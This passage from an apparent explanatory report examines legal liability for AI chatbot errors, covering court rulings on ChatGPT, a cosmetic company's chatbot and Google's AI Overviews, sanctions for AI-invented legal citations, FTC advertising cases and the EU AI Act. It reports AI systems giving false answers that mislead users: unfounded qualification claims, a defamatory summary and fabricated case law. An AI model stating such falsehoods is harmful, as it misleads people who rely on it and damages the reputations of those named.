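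Riehl had also seen much more specific warnings. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, which quotes the judge, ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Because these warnings concerned the answer in dispute, the case suggests that a specific warning can protect a company as well as guide a user. It doesn't show that a general disclaimer would have been enough.

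The other two reasons had little to do with what Riehl believed, so OpenAI would have won without the disclaimers. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless by the standards of its industry, and the judge refused to treat releasing a model known to make mistakes as negligence in itself. That should slightly reassure a supplier afraid to describe its tool's faults. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, and he couldn't recover any other kind.

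Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone could defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this type would be pointless. No court has yet decided whether a disclaimer is enough when the reader knows little about AI, sees only the footer disclaimer, and believes the answer.

### Two German rulings from 2026

German judges were less receptive to the argument that users know AI makes mistakes. In the first case, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's chatbot answered yes. Both are doctors, but neither has that qualification, and the company's website had never claimed they did. The lawsuit concerned misleading advertising, not medical treatment.

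On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial statements. The judges rejected the company's argument that the chatbot worked autonomously. They said the company had enough control over the chatbot, because after the complaint it had quickly stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. They also thought the company should have prevented the error before launch, since patients would obviously ask about qualifications. The company must pay €260 in costs for the association's warning letter and risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims.

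The company also argued that the false answers couldn't influence customers, because customers know that chatbots make mistakes and that their answers need checking. The judges rejected this, saying that many people trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. They added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

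The judges cited no survey for this view of the public, and most people in Kelley and colleagues' survey already expected AI to make mistakes. But a patient can expect mistakes in general and still believe a plain "yes" about a doctor's qualifications. The ruling was not final as of June because the court had allowed an appeal, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

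Sixteen days later, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim injunction against Google. Google's autocomplete had suggested a search for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview (a generated summary above the search results) that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious companies. None of the web pages it cited made that connection.

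Google argued that users could check the overview through its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without turning to the article. They also noted that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link in it.

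The judges found that Google's overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so they didn't have to decide what a visible warning would have changed. ASIS International reports the ruling more broadly than this, saying the court found a disclaimer insufficient to protect Google. Google has said it will appeal.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Hamm ruling with *Moffatt* and reports early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. This also matters when an operator reads a delivery date from the warehouse assistant and promises it to a customer. The footer warned the operator, but the customer never saw it, so the company would struggle to use it as a defense against the customer.

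### Why lawyers can't blame the tool

Courts have been stricter still with lawyers who file invented citations. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions treated such filings as failures of professional verification, not as excusable tool errors.

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings before AI tools existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law. This duty is the same whether the draft came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or a textbook. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge did not object to lawyers using AI for help, but imposed a $5,000 penalty for submitting opinions that didn't exist and standing by them after the court had questioned them.

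A disclaimer therefore doesn't move responsibility in these cases, because the lawyer had to check the tool's output whether or not they saw one. Seeing one is further evidence that they should have checked. They also had the means to check, since looking up a case in a legal database usually takes a few minutes.

Most operators owe no such duty to a court. What they have to check depends on their job and their employer's instructions. The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" is a poor substitute for those instructions. A manager who expects operators to check every figure that goes to a customer should tell them directly.

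### When marketing promises what the disclaimer takes back

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about AI under its general power over deceptive business practices. Its best-known case concerns DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under the settlement, which the FTC finalized in early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a human professional. The FTC also required the company to tell past subscribers about the limits of its legal features.

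Under the FTC's long-standing advertising guidance, a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't correct a false one, so small print would not have solved DoNotPay's problem. A company can qualify its claim by saying that its tool "drafts letters for simple disputes, and a lawyer should review anything important". If the headline instead says "robot lawyer" and the terms say "not a substitute for a lawyer", the two claims contradict each other, and customers are more likely to read the headline.

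The law firm Revision Legal similarly warns businesses that a notice about possible errors is no defense to a consumer protection claim if their chatbot keeps making materially false statements that customers rely on.

Performance statements need evidence as well. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text. Cases like this may make suppliers reluctant to publish any error rate, but it is safer to publish one with its basis, such as "wrong in 20 of 100 single-day counts that we checked in November". A supplier can defend that statement by producing the 100 checks, and an operator can use it.

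### What the EU AI Act requires

The parts of the EU AI Act that already apply to ordinary office assistants require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but not that the AI may be wrong. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them in their work. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
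|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | February 2, 2025 (weakened in July 2026) |
| Article 50(1) | Providers | Make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Providers | Mark generated content in a machine-readable way | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for systems already on the market) |
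| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply detailed instructions, including on accuracy and known risks | December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces the original wording of Article 4, which required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to supporting the development of AI literacy, on the grounds that the old duty didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), companies no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. A short course on checking the assistant's counts would be a natural way to comply, but a footer alone would be weak.

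Article 50 does little to help an operator decide whether to believe the "47". A label such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant" can satisfy its first paragraph, and the marking required by its second is for software to detect. The same regulation gave older systems until December 2, 2026, to add that marking, but AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the delay doesn't cover the other transparency duties.

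Article 13 comes much closer to what an operator needs. It requires instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. These instructions therefore include both a scope statement and a performance statement. However, the provider has to give them to the deployer, so an operator may never see them unless the employer passes them on.

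"High-risk" also covers more than physical danger. Annex III includes systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A tool that ranks résumés is non-safety-critical in the sense used here, but a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job, so its provider will generally have to supply the detailed instructions.

The warehouse assistant could fall into the same category, because Annex III also includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. It probably falls outside the list if it only counts work orders, but it may fall inside if the supplier starts advertising it as a way to rank mechanics by the orders they close. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions and sales material. If the supplier did advertise it that way, a line in the help pages excluding staff evaluation would conflict with the advertising.

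Complying with the Act doesn't settle who is liable for a wrong answer, either. In the Google case, the Munich judges noted that the Act lets people complain to a regulator but does not affect their existing legal claims.

### Who should do the checking?

The best argument for making users responsible is that they are often the only people who can check. OpenAI couldn't have reviewed Riehl's summary before it appeared, while Riehl knew the foundation and could check it in an afternoon. The AEI commentary defends the *Walters* outcome as sound policy. The same is true in the warehouse, where the operator can open the work order list and the supplier usually can't. If suppliers had to pay for every wrong count, they might charge far more for the tool or stop answering such questions.

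The opposing argument is that a disclaimer can shift the risk to people who have no practical way to check. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling as "the accountability we need". Moffatt could have clicked the link, but couldn't have known that the page was more reliable than the chatbot. An operator without access to the site's records is worse off, because they can't follow the instruction to "check important information".

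Both arguments depend on who can prevent the error with the least work, and that varies with the error. Suppose the assistant regularly counts opened orders instead of closed ones, and the supplier could fix this in 40 hours. If 500 operators each spend four minutes a day checking for it, their checks take about 33 hours a day, so by the second day they have taken longer than the fix would. A warning is then a poor excuse for leaving the fault in place. The Hamm judges took a similar view when they saw how easily the company had corrected its chatbot.

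Other errors are easier to catch on site. If a mechanic closed three orders on paper and hasn't entered them yet, the supplier can't know that the count is too low, but the operator may. It is fair to leave that check to the operator if they have a login to the work order system and a few minutes to use it before the report is due.
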